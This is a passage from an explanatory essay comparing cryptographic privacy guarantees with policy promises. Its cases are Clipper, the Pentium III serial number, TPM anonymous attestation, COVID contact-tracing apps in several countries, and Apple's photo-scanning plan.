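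AT&T remained the only company to make a full Clipper product. Blaze doubts that a better checksum would have saved Clipper. The database of keys would have been an attractive target for spies, and Clipper required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. By the end of the 1990s, the government had given up on key escrow and relaxed the export rules. Police had warned that strong encryption would shield criminals, but Blaze cites official figures showing that investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretap cases in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could often get the unencrypted data from a computer at one end of the conversation.

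The chip that Nvidia now cites as a warning therefore failed largely because buyers rejected it. They could do so because they had alternatives, which owners of advanced AI chips mostly lack.

### The Pentium III serial number

The next controversy began in January 1999, when Intel disclosed that every Pentium III would contain a unique serial number. The number was meant to make online shopping more secure by helping to verify who was buying, according to CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999). Any program on the computer could read it.

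The American Civil Liberties Union's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999) includes its letter warning Intel that companies could use a processor's serial number to combine their records of one person. Websites already recognised returning visitors with cookies, small files stored by the browser, but each site's cookie identified a visitor only to that site. The serial number would be the same for every site.

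Intel (1999) supplied a Windows program that let owners switch access to the processor's serial number on or off. Gladman (1999), in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, explained why this gave them little protection. The processor had one instruction for reading the number and another for blocking access until the next restart. Intel's program blocked access as Windows started, but until then the number was readable. Any installed program could arrange for part of its code to run during start-up, read the number before the block took effect, and keep a copy. The owner would see the switch set to "off" and have no sign that the number had been read.

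Intel also recommended a setting in the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC. This would block access to the number earlier, so software would have to tamper with the firmware to get round it. But computer makers did not have to offer the setting, and Intel initially advised leaving the number readable by default. Few home users would have known how to change the setting.

Gladman thought that reading the number against an owner's wishes would almost certainly be illegal in Britain. The law would deter honest software companies, but Gladman was more worried about hackers, who would ignore it, and police and intelligence agencies, which would often be exempt. Gladman thought even the BIOS setting was unlikely to deter these groups.

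In the United States, two privacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to halt shipments of the chip. They also wanted computer makers to sell Pentium III machines only with the serial number securely disabled, Tech Monitor reported. Consumer Action and the Gay and Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation later added material to the complaint, which accused Intel of unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Pentium III serial number protest gains*. Three other groups called for a boycott. In a Q&A published by The Register (2000), Intel called them "more extreme" organisations and cited its software switch as evidence of its commitment to privacy. By then it was also advising computer makers to ship the feature turned off.

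Intel's control over its own circuits was less reliable than its statements implied. In March 1999 the company confirmed that some mobile Pentium II processors also had a working serial number (Oldfield, 1999, in *Network*). Intel said it had included the circuit to test manufacturing and had meant to switch it off before shipping. A customer was able to discover the mistake because ordinary software could read the number. A function that responded only to a secret command would have been much harder to find.

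The serial number was also poor evidence for an online shop. The processor did not sign it, so a fraudster could use a program that sent the shop any number, while honest users could still be tracked. Gladman noted that the security benefit could be no better than the security of the software doing the check.

Intel left the number out of the Pentium III's successor, the Pentium 4. That gave buyers of later chips a stronger guarantee than any switch, although the Pentium IIIs already sold kept their numbers. *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) describes the number as the first step in a larger plan by Intel to build security functions into the main processor. Anderson writes that the public reaction led Intel to pause and seek "safety in numbers" by forming a consortium with Microsoft and others. The consortium, later called the Trusted Computing Group, produced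 the standard for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

### How a signature can follow its owner

A TPM is a small chip that usually sits on a computer's main circuit board. As the computer starts, the TPM stores hashes of the software that loads. It can hold an encryption key and release it only if the hashes have not changed, which protects files if a virus has altered the operating system. It can also sign the hashes for remote attestation, as AI chips now do.

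Each TPM has a permanent key pair called the endorsement key. If the chip signed every attestation with it, a bank, a pharmacy and a political forum would all see the same public key and could combine their records. The key would be a more dangerous identifier than Intel's serial number because the user could not fake it. Giving every TPM the same key would make them indistinguishable, but Camenisch (2007) points out in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* that one person who extracted and published that key would make every TPM's signature worthless.

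The consortium's first remedy was a *privacy certification authority*, a company that would stand between the TPM and the services it dealt with. The TPM would create a new key pair and send the public key to the authority, using the endorsement key to prove it was genuine. The authority would certify the new key, and the bank would see only that key and its certificate. If the TPM used a different key with the pharmacy, the bank and the pharmacy could not link their records on their own.

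But the authority knew which new keys belonged to which TPM. If it shared its records with the bank, or if someone stole them, the bank could identify the chip. In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002), a defence of the TPM, the IBM researcher David Safford stressed that owners could choose their authority and use a different one for each identity. That would reduce how much any one company knew, but each would still know which chip was behind the keys it had certified. The limit on tracking was a policy promise about how these companies would use their records.

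### Replacing the promise with a proof

*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) removed the need for that promise. Under its scheme, the company that certifies a TPM, called the issuer, could hand over all its records without revealing where the TPM had used its certificate. Ernest Brickell had also served on the Skipjack panel.

The TPM must first join by generating a secret number *f* and using its endorsement key to show the issuer that it is genuine. It sends the issuer a commitment to *f*, which the issuer signs without learning *f*. The TPM and its computer then turn the signature into a certificate for *f*.

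Later, when a bank asks for an attestation, the TPM and its computer give a zero-knowledge proof that they hold a valid certificate for some secret number. They don't show the certificate itself, because the issuer would recognise it. Fresh random numbers make every proof look different, so the bank can't use it to recognise the TPM.

That leaves the problem of a thief who extracts *f* from a TPM and uses it in fake ones. To deal with this, each signature includes a tag,

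*N* = ζ^*f* mod Γ,

where Γ is a large prime number, "mod Γ" means the remainder after dividing by Γ, and ζ is a base number. The TPM's computer can pick ζ at random or calculate it from the name of the service.

For example, suppose Γ is 23 and *f* is 7. If the bank's name gives the base 2, its tag is the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 23, which is 13. The bank sees 13 on every visit, so it can recognise a returning customer. If the pharmacy's name gives the base 3, its tag is the remainder when 3^7 = 2,187 is divided by 23, which is 2. With numbers this small, anyone could try every possible *f* and discover that both tags come from the same one. Camenisch suggests a prime of 1,632 bits, for which cryptographers believe that nobody can find *f* or link the tags.

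If someone publishes a stolen *f*, any service can calculate the tag that *f* would produce and reject signatures carrying it. Anyone who obtained *f* could use the same calculation to recognise the chip's past signatures, so the owner's anonymity still depends on the chip keeping *f* secret.

| Who | What they learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Which TPM joined | Its secret number and where it later signs |
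| One service | That a certified TPM signed, and a tag for the chosen base | Which TPM it was |
| Two services with different bases | Two tags | Whether the tags came from the same TPM |
| Issuer and service together | What each knew separately | Which TPM made the signature |
| The computer containing the TPM | Which services its TPM signs for | The TPM's secret number |

The scheme would be enough for a customer who only needs to know that a genuine chip is protecting some data, but export officials need to know which chip has gone missing.

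### What the proof left open

The last row of the table matters because software on the computer can always add the owner's name to a message. Camenisch says the scheme restores privacy once the owner removes such software. But the scheme limits only what a signature reveals. A company can still demand a name before it serves a customer, or insist on the same base for years to build up a history under one tag.

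The scheme also had a mistake. Smyth, Ryan and Chen noticed that the TPM sends a similar tag to the issuer when it joins (*Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, 2015). If the issuer and a service used the same name, the two tags would be identical, and the issuer could link the service's tag to the TPM that had joined. An eavesdropper who saw both exchanges could do the same. The names could easily match by accident, for example if a company issued certificates and ran a service under one name.

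The original scheme put a 0 before the name when calculating the base. A small repair put a 1 there for services, so the issuer's base and the service's base always differ. It required changing the computer's software but not the TPM. A program for checking security protocols found the problem in 39 seconds and confirmed in 26 seconds that the new version was private, within a simplified model that assumes perfect cryptography. Outsiders could test the scheme without an invitation because, unlike Skipjack, it was public.

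*On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, by Leung, Chen and Mitchell, examines another weakness, in which a dishonest issuer hides identifying information in the certificates. For instance, the issuer could give each TPM a different public key and later recognise the TPM by that key. The paper concludes that the attack would be feasible only if nobody checked on issuers. Owners could do some of this checking themselves by comparing the keys they had received, which is much easier than auditing what a company does with its private records.

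### Who controls the computer

Direct anonymous attestation dealt with tracking. Anderson was more worried about control, and argued that trusted computing would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software.

The argument is that companies can refuse to serve computers that don't run software they approve. Suppose Disney's server asks a computer to prove that it is running an approved film player. If the proof is valid, the server sends the film in a form that only this player can open. The player then enforces Disney's terms, such as a fee for every viewing. If the owner modifies the player to remove the fee, its hash changes and the server does not send the film. The TPM does not stop the owner from running other software, but the owner needs the approved player to watch the film.

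Anderson expected Microsoft to gain even more from documents. A law firm that received protected files from a thousand clients would need each client's permission to move them to a rival word processor. Courts could order software companies to delete a defamatory document wherever it was stored, and governments could use the same power to suppress political writing.

In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, made a similar case. He wrote that media and computer companies were planning to make people's computers obey the companies instead of their owners. The version on the GNU Project's website adds that users could not protect themselves by studying the terms in advance, because once they depended on a program, its maker could change the terms through an automatic upgrade.

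Safford replied to an earlier edition of Anderson's list of questions that critics had confused the TPM with Microsoft's more ambitious Palladium project and with copy protection. The TPM responded to requests and could not control which programs ran. Its specification had no list of banned software. Owners could disable it, and on IBM's machines they could also unplug it. A chip for protecting films would need to withstand tampering by its owner, and IBM had not designed the TPM to do that. Safford disliked copy protection too, but thought that blaming the TPM for it was like blaming encryption for terrorism.

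Safford was right on the technical point, and in his 2003 edition Anderson describes the chip as a passive monitor and says that the design had changed. The off switch is a weaker reply, because it protects owners only while the services they need accept a computer whose TPM is off. The foreign cloud companies that must now run Nvidia's monitoring tool are in much the same position. Safford's point about tampering was true of the chips of 2002, but nothing prevented manufacturers from making later chips harder to tamper with.

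EFF's *Trusted Computing* (2003) called the architecture "a misguided implementation of a valuable idea". It mainly criticized remote attestation, which lets outsiders make demands about an owner's software. An owner can benefit from securely stored encryption keys without proving anything to outsiders.

### Which warnings came true

For years, few people used the TPM. Smyth and colleagues cite an estimate that over 500 million computers contained the version with anonymous attestation, and another that owners had switched on only 5% of these modules, which would be about 25 million. Most of the chips therefore did not track anyone, and the proof that they could sign anonymously had no practical effect on their owners' privacy.

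Stallman had called the early TPM harmless only because it failed to make remote attestation practical, and he warned that later attempts might succeed. In 2021 Microsoft began requiring a newer version, TPM 2.0, for Windows 11. In *www/philosophy can-you-trust.html*, a revision of the same essay, Stallman (2023) added that this version "really does support remote attestation and DRM" (digital rights management) and that the threat had become "terrifyingly real".

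That is true of what the chip can do, but less true of how companies have used it. Windows uses the TPM mostly as Safford hoped, to protect the keys that encrypt a computer's disk. Anderson's forecast that trusted computing would make it harder to cheat at games has partly come true. Valorant, for example, won't run on Windows 11 unless the TPM is on, so players who switch it off can't play. But Microsoft did not use the TPM to stop rival word processors from opening Word files, and PCs did not start searching for pirated songs and deleting them.

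Other predictions came true without the TPM. Anderson expected people to rent software instead of buying it, and many now do, but companies enforce payment through online accounts. Stallman warned of "1984-style retroactive erasure", and in 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindle e-readers after a dispute over the rights. Amazon could do this without attestation because it already controlled the Kindle's software.

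## Contact-tracing apps in the COVID-19 pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments offered phone apps that warned users if they had spent time near someone infected. The apps differed greatly in what their operators could learn, though critics suspected all of them of tracking their users. In some countries, a government server identified who had met an infected person, and officials promised to use the data only for that purpose. In others, each phone checked this for its own user, so the government never received the data. Because the apps did much the same job at the same time, they allow a closer comparison of promises and built-in limits than Clipper or the TPM does.

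### Matching on the phone

In April 2020 a group of mostly European researchers published a decentralised design called DP-3T. Its first author was Carmela Troncoso, whose road-toll example also moved a calculation onto the user's own device. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020), the following month's version, describes three variants. Apple and Google built Exposure Notification, a system very similar to one of them, into iPhones and Android phones, and health authorities offered apps that used it.

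Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) gives the details. In outline, the system has five steps:

1. Every day, the phone picks a random 16-byte number, the *daily key*. It stores the keys for the last 14 days.
2. The phone uses the daily key and the time to compute short-lived identifiers, which it broadcasts by Bluetooth. It switches to a new one about every 15 minutes.
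3. Other phones nearby store the identifiers they receive, along with the time and the strength of the signal.
4. If the user tests positive and agrees to share the result, the phone uploads its daily keys for the days when the user could have infected others.
5. A server publishes these keys. Every phone downloads them, recomputes the identifiers and looks for matches in its own records. If the contact was long and close enough, the phone warns its user.

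Suppose Anna sits near Ben on a tram on Monday, and Ben tests positive on Wednesday. Ben's phone uploads Monday's key. Anna's phone computes the key's 144 identifiers, one for every ten minutes of the day, and finds one that it received on the tram. It warns Anna without naming Ben. The server has no record that the two met, because Anna's phone does the matching and sends nothing back.

Anyone with Ben's daily key can compute the identifiers, but working backward from the identifiers to the key is impractical. Without the key, someone who picks up two identifiers can't tell that they came from the same phone. Fourteen daily keys take up only 224 bytes and replace a list of 2,016 identifiers.

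### What stayed hidden

The only keys the server held were the daily keys of people who had tested positive, and it published those. It had no record of where those people had been or whom they had met. Troncoso and colleagues call the server "untrusted" for privacy, meaning that users' privacy should survive even if someone seizes the server. A court could order the operator to hand over everything on it and still not get a list of Ben's contacts. The design itself limits the operator, and anyone who can inspect the app and its traffic can check this.

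Uploading a key reveals the phone's network address to the server. Under Google's specification, the server "must not retain metadata" from uploads once it has published the keys, which is a policy promise. DP-3T has every phone send dummy uploads so that someone watching the network can't tell who has tested positive, but these don't hide the address from the server.

Infected users had less protection from the people around them. A neighbour could modify the app to record exactly when it received each identifier. Once Ben's key became public, the neighbour could see that an infected person had been nearby at 8:10 on Monday, and might remember who was there. Someone with Bluetooth receivers across a city could use the same key to follow Ben's movements for that day. Even an unmodified app could reveal Ben's infection to Anna if he was the only person she had met in two weeks.

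The three DP-3T variants limit this tracking to different degrees, and those that limit it more require larger downloads. Troncoso and colleagues calculated the download sizes for Germany's peak of 6,294 new cases a day.

| Variant | What the server publishes for each infected person | How long others can link the person's identifiers | Daily download per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | One key, from which phones compute those for later days | The whole infectious period | 0.19 MB |
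| Hybrid | A separate key for every four hours | Four hours | 2.88 MB |
| Unlinkable | Hashed identifiers in a compact filter | Only while one identifier lasts | 17.29 MB |

The unlinkable variant uses a Cuckoo filter, a data structure that lets a phone check whether a set contains an identifier without downloading a list of the set's members. Apple and Google chose a version of the hybrid variant with one key per day, although Troncoso and colleagues recommended a new key every two or four hours.

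*Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020), a review of several designs, objected that DP-3T "leaks too much unnecessary information about the infected users to the public". The objection is fair for the low-cost variant, and Troncoso and colleagues concede that central servers hide the time of each contact better from other users. But to exploit this leak, someone must have been near the infected person or had receivers there, whereas the operator of a central server can learn about contacts across a whole country remotely.

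### TraceTogether and the forgotten law

Singapore's app, TraceTogether, also exchanged identifiers by Bluetooth. In June 2020 the minister in charge told parliament that the app encrypted the record of a user's contacts and stored it on their phone (Balakrishnan, 2020, *TraceTogether Programme*). The description closely resembled DP-3T's design, but TraceTogether's server created the identifiers and sent them to the phones, so it could work out which user any identifier belonged to. When people tested positive, their phones uploaded the identifiers received from others. If Ben and Anna had used TraceTogether, the government would have learned that Anna had been near Ben.

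This gave health officials a list of people to call, which the decentralised design does not provide. Together with other digital tools, TraceTogether cut the average time for contact tracing from four days to less than one and a half days, according to *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. However, only a promise kept other officials from obtaining the list.

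In a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), an opposition member of parliament recalled that several ministers had made that promise from at least mid-2020. On 4 January 2021, another member asked whether the police could use the data. Desmond Tan, a minister of state, replied that the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain "any data, including TraceTogether (TT) data" (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*).

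The police already had this power when ministers gave their assurances, so the promise was wrong from the start. Nobody had changed the law or broken into the server. According to the Workers' Party speech, the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, admitted he had forgotten about the legal code. Malay Mail (2021) reported that he told parliament "I got blindsided". If that is true, the failure required no bad faith. Users could not have discovered the mistake by examining the app, because the police power was in the legal code.

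Parliament passed a new law on 2 February. The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) limits public agencies to using identifiable data for contact tracing, but lets the police use it for seven categories of serious offence:

- unlawful use or possession of firearms, explosives and other dangerous weapons;
- terrorism;
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injury;
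- drug offences that carry the death penalty;
- escape from custody by someone likely to harm others;
- kidnapping and hostage-taking;
- rape and other serious sexual assault.

An official who misuses the data faces a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The limits override any other written law, including the code that ministers had overlooked, and people may refuse an order that breaches the limits. Ministers cannot add to the list of offences on their own. Once a minister decides that the pandemic no longer requires the system, its administrator must stop collecting data and delete the data it already has.

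This was a much better promise than the old one because courts could enforce it and it carried penalties. But it also gave explicit legal backing to the police access that ministers had once ruled out, and a later parliament could lengthen the list. Users still could not confirm that their data had been deleted. Mothership (2021) reported that the government continued to call TraceTogether "fundamentally privacy-protecting by design" because it collected no satellite coordinates. This description was accurate about what the app collected but did not cover who could use the data.

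### How police obtained encrypted check-ins in Mainz

Luca, a privately developed German app, recorded visits to restaurants and other venues instead of contacts between phones. Users registered their names and contact details, then scanned a code at the door. According to Liberties, a European civil-rights group, Luca encrypted each guest's details twice, first on the guest's phone with a key from the health authority and then at check-in with the venue's key. The data then went to Luca's central servers, but neither the company nor the venue could read it alone.

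On 29 November 2021 a man fell while leaving a restaurant in Mainz, and died a few days later. Police wanted to find witnesses, and at their request the local health department reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant, which gave police the details of at least 21 guests (The National, *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*, 2022). The app's developer, Culture4Life, said that the department had "probably" done this under pressure from the police or at their request, and had obtained the restaurant's consent (TheBlaze).

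The police did not need to break the encryption, because the two parties with keys used them in the normal way and the software had no way to distinguish a simulated infection from a real one. As with Clipper, only the people holding the keys could check that a request was proper. Luca's encryption did limit what its developer could do. The developer said it routinely turned down police requests because it could not read the data.

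DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* reports that German rules already allowed only health departments to see the decrypted details, and only to trace infections. Officials in Mainz ignored a law that protected the guests, unlike the police in Singapore, who had acted within a law that ministers had forgotten. Prosecutors apologised to the people they had contacted, and the data protection authority opened an inquiry, but only after the police had obtained the names.

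Luca's encryption also relied on its servers to give out genuine keys. Christian Rossow, a security researcher, pointed out in an interview with the German research centre CISPA that an attacker who controlled the servers could supply false keys. Both layers of encryption would then use the attacker's keys, so the attacker could read everything. Rossow contrasted this with Germany's decentralised Corona-Warn-App, whose servers never processed personal data.

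Exposure Notification would have been of little use to the Mainz police. 9to5Mac (2022) notes that the system could not be abused in the same way because it does not track locations. If a health department had published a false positive, some phones might have warned their owners, but the department would still not have had a list of guests.

### A line in the Android log

The decentralised design had its own failure in February 2021, when the privacy firm AppCensus found that Google's version wrote sensitive data to the Android system log, a record that phones keep to help engineers find faults. AppCensus' *Why Google Should Stop Logging Contact-Tracing Data* explains that the log contained every identifier the phone sent or received and, for each one received, the other phone's current Bluetooth address.

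Ordinary apps can't read the log, but many apps that manufacturers install before sale can. AppCensus counted 54 such apps on one Xiaomi phone and 89 on one Samsung phone. If an app uploaded the logs from both Anna's and Ben's phones, its maker could match the identifiers Ben's phone had sent with those Anna's had received, and conclude that the two had met. The maker could also compare the identifiers with the published keys to see who had tested positive. Some companies collect databases of where they have observed Bluetooth addresses, which could add locations to these records. An iPhone would not have fully protected Ben, because Anna's Android phone would still have logged the identifiers it received from his.

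AppCensus stressed that this was an error in Google's software and that decentralised tracing itself was sound. Joel Reardon, who found the error, told The Markup that Google could fix it by removing one line of code (*Google Promised Its Contact Tracing App Was Completely Private*, 2021). Reardon reported the problem on 19 February. AppCensus says Google dismissed its concerns until The Markup asked about them in April, while Google says it began sending out a fix immediately. Neither Reardon nor Google found evidence that anyone had used the data.

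Even so, for months Google had been telling users that the record of their contacts would not leave the phone unless they chose to share it, without knowing whether other companies' apps were uploading the logs. The cryptography behind the daily keys still protected data on its way between phones and on the server, but the leak was inside the phone. Outsiders were able to find it by running the system on their own phones and reading the log, whereas the police power in Singapore left no such trace on anyone's device.

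### Installation without asking in Massachusetts

Massachusetts first offered its app, MassNotify, as an ordinary Android download in April 2021. About 5,000 people installed it, according to residents who later sued the state. In June, Google began automatically adding a new version to the settings of Android phones. In their lawsuit, the residents said this version was added to over a million phones and called it spyware.

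Google replied that notifications worked "only if a user proactively turns it on", as quoted in XDA Developers' *Google silently installed Massachusetts' contact tracing app onto users' phones*. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2023) made the same point and added that the state had received only anonymous totals, such as the number of active users. But it acknowledged that the state had no technical means of removing the software from people's phones. Google could remove it only through an update to all Android devices.

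The residents alleged that the software logged hardware addresses even when notifications were off, and that the state could use the addresses to trace people's movements. The risk they described closely resembles the one AppCensus found. However, the state pointed out in its brief that they gave no facts showing that officials had ever examined a log.

The brief also wrongly says that phones sent the codes they exchanged to central servers, which did the matching. In Google's specification, each phone does its own matching. This error made MassNotify sound more intrusive than it was. Since the lawyers defending the app got its central privacy feature wrong, it is hard to expect its users to have understood it.

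The judge refused to dismiss the case, finding that the residents had plausibly alleged a violation of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. The ruling did not establish that the state had tracked anyone. Under a settlement the judge approved on 31 March 2026, the health department must destroy the data it received and, for five years, may not have such software installed without the owner's permission (Stieber, 2026, *Massachusetts Agrees to Delete Data From App It 'Secretly Installed' During Pandemic*). The department admitted no wrongdoing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Massachusetts Agrees to Delete Data Collected by Covid 'Spyware'* (2025), the ban exempts installations that the law authorises.

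### Two companies in control

Exposure Notification shifted power from governments to Apple and Google. Because the operating system creates the identifiers, a health ministry cannot track people by altering its app to broadcast a permanent one. This protects users from the ministry, but not from the two companies. They decided a daily key was private enough, and Google put the feature on a million phones whose owners had not asked for it.

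Apple and Google could also change the system. Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* promises that the system "will only be used" by public health authorities to manage COVID-19. But the cryptography doesn't prevent a software update from extending it to another disease or sending the matching results to a server. Apple's power to update its software later became controversial again, over a plan to scan users' photos. Nvidia has similar power over its chips' firmware.

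Troncoso and colleagues assumed that developers would not tamper with their own apps because someone would notice. AppCensus's report of the Android log problem gives that assumption some support, though it came nine months after Google launched the system. A deliberate change could be harder to find than an entry in a log that researchers already knew how to read.

### Did the better design win more users?

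TraceTogether was more widely adopted than the decentralised apps, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people had chosen apps mainly for their privacy. The adoption figures for Canada and Virginia come from The Markup, and dividing them by population gives the percentages.

| App | Where matching took place | Reported adoption | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether, Singapore | Government server | 4.7 million people, February 2021 | Nearly 90% of eligible residents |
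| NHS COVID-19, England and Wales | Phones | 16.5 million regular users, late 2020 | 28% of the population |
| COVIDWISE, Virginia | Phones | Over 2 million users | 23% of the population |
| COVID Alert, Canada | Phones | Over 6 million downloads, January 2021 | 16% of the population |

The Singapore figure comes from late February, after the dispute over police access (The Nation's *Contact tracing process shortened with almost 90% of Singapore residents using TraceTogether*, 2021). Gerald Giam, an opposition member of parliament, had warned that police access could reduce adoption (Giam, 2021, *TraceTogether and police investigations*). At the start of February, the government put participation at more than 80% of the population. Because the two figures use different bases, we can't conclude from them that participation rose, but there is no sign in them that it collapsed.

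The adoption figures also don't show that Singaporeans were happy with the arrangement. They include everyone who had downloaded the app or collected a small Bluetooth token that did the same job, even those who later stopped using it, perhaps in protest, by switching off Bluetooth or leaving the token at home. People could use either to check in at venues, and in October 2020 the government announced plans to make this compulsory at many of them. Someone who distrusted the police might therefore have got the app or token just to be able to enter places such as shopping malls.

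The best evidence that a private design could attract enough users to be useful comes from England and Wales. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant et al., Nature, 2021) covers the period from the app's launch on 24 September 2020 to the end of that year. The app sent about 1.7 million notifications, or 4.2 for every infected user who agreed to alert others. About 6% of those notified went on to develop symptoms and test positive, similar to the rate among close contacts found by human tracers.

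The study estimated the number of infections prevented in two ways. A model based on the number of notifications and the 6% rate gave 284,000 cases averted (range 108,000 to 450,000). A comparison of neighbouring areas that were similar except in how many people used the app gave 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000), according to the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*. Each additional percentage point of users reduced cases by an estimated 0.8% using the first method and 2.3% using the second.

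The larger estimate is probably less reliable, because people in areas with many users may also have been more careful in other ways. Michelle Kendall, one of the study's authors, writes that it was hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the app (Kendall, 2021, *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app*). The app's privacy made this harder by leaving the researchers with very little data. A central server would have made the benefit easier to measure. Despite this uncertainty, the two ranges overlap, and even the low end of the more cautious one is more than 100,000 cases averted in about three months.

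The study shows that a decentralised app can work when 28% of the population uses it, but not whether those people joined because of the design or whether a central server would have attracted more or fewer users. Countries also differed in their outbreaks, rules, publicity and trust in government, so comparing uptake between them can't isolate the effect of privacy. A fairer test would be to offer randomly chosen groups the same app with different privacy designs and compare installation rates.

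Surveys of willingness to install have a different problem, because people answering a general question about contact-tracing apps are not choosing between central and decentralised designs, and what they say they will do may differ from what they do. In spring 2020 the security company ESET found that nearly three in four Americans rejected such apps, citing privacy and surveillance, according to StateScoop's *Massachusetts public health agency settles contact-tracing app lawsuit, agrees to delete data*. The finding still suggests that the fear was widespread before most Americans had an app to judge.

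None of these numbers directly measures belief in surveillance claims, because people can install an app they suspect of spying, or fail to install it for reasons other than distrust. In Massachusetts, Google made a million installations automatically, so the state could learn almost nothing about consent from them.

There is better evidence that a private design did not prevent the suspicion. In June 2020, Facebook posts warned Android users that Google had signed them up to a tracing app. AAP FactCheck's *What it really means when "COVID-19 exposure notifications" is in your phone* (2020) traced the claim to the new setting on their phones, which the people posting had mistaken for the Australian government's own, unrelated app. A year later, software did appear on phones in Massachusetts without their owners' permission. It was off by default and its design kept the owners' contacts from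 the state, but people who found it had to take Google's word for both.

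## Apple's photo-scanning plan and Private Cloud Compute

In August 2021, just over a year after releasing Exposure Notification with Google, Apple announced that iPhones would check their users' photos for known images of child sexual abuse. As in contact tracing, the phone would do part of the matching, and cryptography would keep most of the results from the company. Few researchers disputed the cryptography, but many opposed the plan, and Apple dropped it. In 2024, Apple took a different approach with its AI servers, publishing their software so that outsiders could check how the servers handle people's requests.

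### Matching photos without seeing them

The plan covered only photos that a user was uploading to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo library. It relied on NeuralHash, Apple's version of a *perceptual hash*, which, unlike an ordinary hash, is meant to stay the same when someone crops, resizes or compresses a picture. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearinghouse that may legally keep abuse images, would supply hashes of known abuse images, and Apple would not hold the images themselves.

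The phone and Apple's servers would then compare hashes by *private set intersection*, a way for two parties to find the items their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, by the security engineer Eric Rescorla, explains the process. In outline, it had four steps:

1. Apple disguises each listed hash with a secret key and puts the results in a table, which it ships inside the iPhone's operating system. Random values fill the empty rows.
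2. The phone hashes a photo and uses the hash to pick a row. From the hash and the row, it calculates an encryption key and a helper value.
3. The phone encrypts a small package of information about the photo. It uploads the package and the helper value together as a "voucher", but keeps the encryption key.
4. Apple's server combines the helper value with its own secret key. If the photo's hash matches the one behind the row, the result is the phone's encryption key, and the package opens.

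The last step depends on how exponents multiply. Let *a* be Apple's secret key, *x* a number derived from a listed hash, and *y* the number derived in the same way from the photo. The row contains *x*^*a*, and Apple also publishes *g*^*a* for a fixed number *g*. The phone picks two random numbers, *r* and *s*. It sends the helper value *Q* = *y*^*r* × *g*^*s* and makes its encryption key from

*K* = (*x*^*a*)^*r* × (*g*^*a*)^*s*.

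The server raises *Q* to the power *a*, which gives *y*^(*ar*) × *g*^(*as*). If *x* = *y*, this is *K*. If not, the server gets a different number and can't open the package.

The phone does the same calculation whether or not a photo matches, so the match result is never available on the phone. Users therefore can't test which pictures are on the list or find out what Apple is looking for.

### Thirty matches

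One match would not have let Apple see anything, because the package held a low-resolution copy of the photo inside a second encrypted layer. All of a phone's packages used the same key for this inner layer, and each contained one share of that key.

The shares of the key worked like points on a graph. If the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, one point doesn't reveal it, because lines through that point can cross at any height. Two points determine the line and reveal the secret. Apple planned to use a curve that takes 30 points to determine, so 29 matches would reveal nothing about the key.

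To hide the number of matches, the phone would mix in fake vouchers whose first layer would open but whose shares were useless. Apple (2021) wrote in its security review that its servers therefore could not count an account's real matches below the threshold. But Rescorla points out in Educated Guesswork that the number of vouchers that open still sets a maximum on real matches, and that a server that knows how often phones send fakes can estimate the actual number.

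Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion. It compared 100 million innocent photos with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults found none. For safety, Apple then assumed one false match per million photos, about 33 times the measured rate. At that rate, a library of five million photos would average five false matches. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about three in 100 trillion, so Apple's figure looks sound for accidental errors. But the errors may not be independent, because someone who takes 40 nearly identical pictures of the same scene could get 40 false matches at once.

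The figure also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. An early version of NeuralHash was already on iPhones, and researchers soon extracted it. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had made pictures that shared a hash with an unrelated image. Someone could send a victim 30 harmless pictures that matched listed ones. Apple planned to run a second, secret hash on its servers and then have an employee look at the low-resolution copies before reporting anyone to NCMEC. These checks would probably have protected the victim, though attackers could still have overwhelmed the reviewers with false alarms.

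### Who fills the database

The cryptography limited Apple to photos on the list but did not determine what the list contained. Apple's first announcement named only NCMEC as a source. After criticism, the company said it would use only hashes supplied by organisations in more than one country, and it disclosed the threshold of 30, as ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reported.

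Under the new rule, at least two child-safety organisations in separate jurisdictions had to submit a hash independently. Apple openly assumed that one of them might submit a hash of the wrong image, by mistake or because a government forced it to. Apple also planned to publish a single hash of the whole table for each version of its operating system, which users could compare with the one on their own phones. Auditors could visit Apple and confirm that the table contained only hashes common to the organisations' lists. They would not need to see the images, so they could confirm where a hash had come from but not what the original image showed.

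| Limit | What held it in place |
|---|---|
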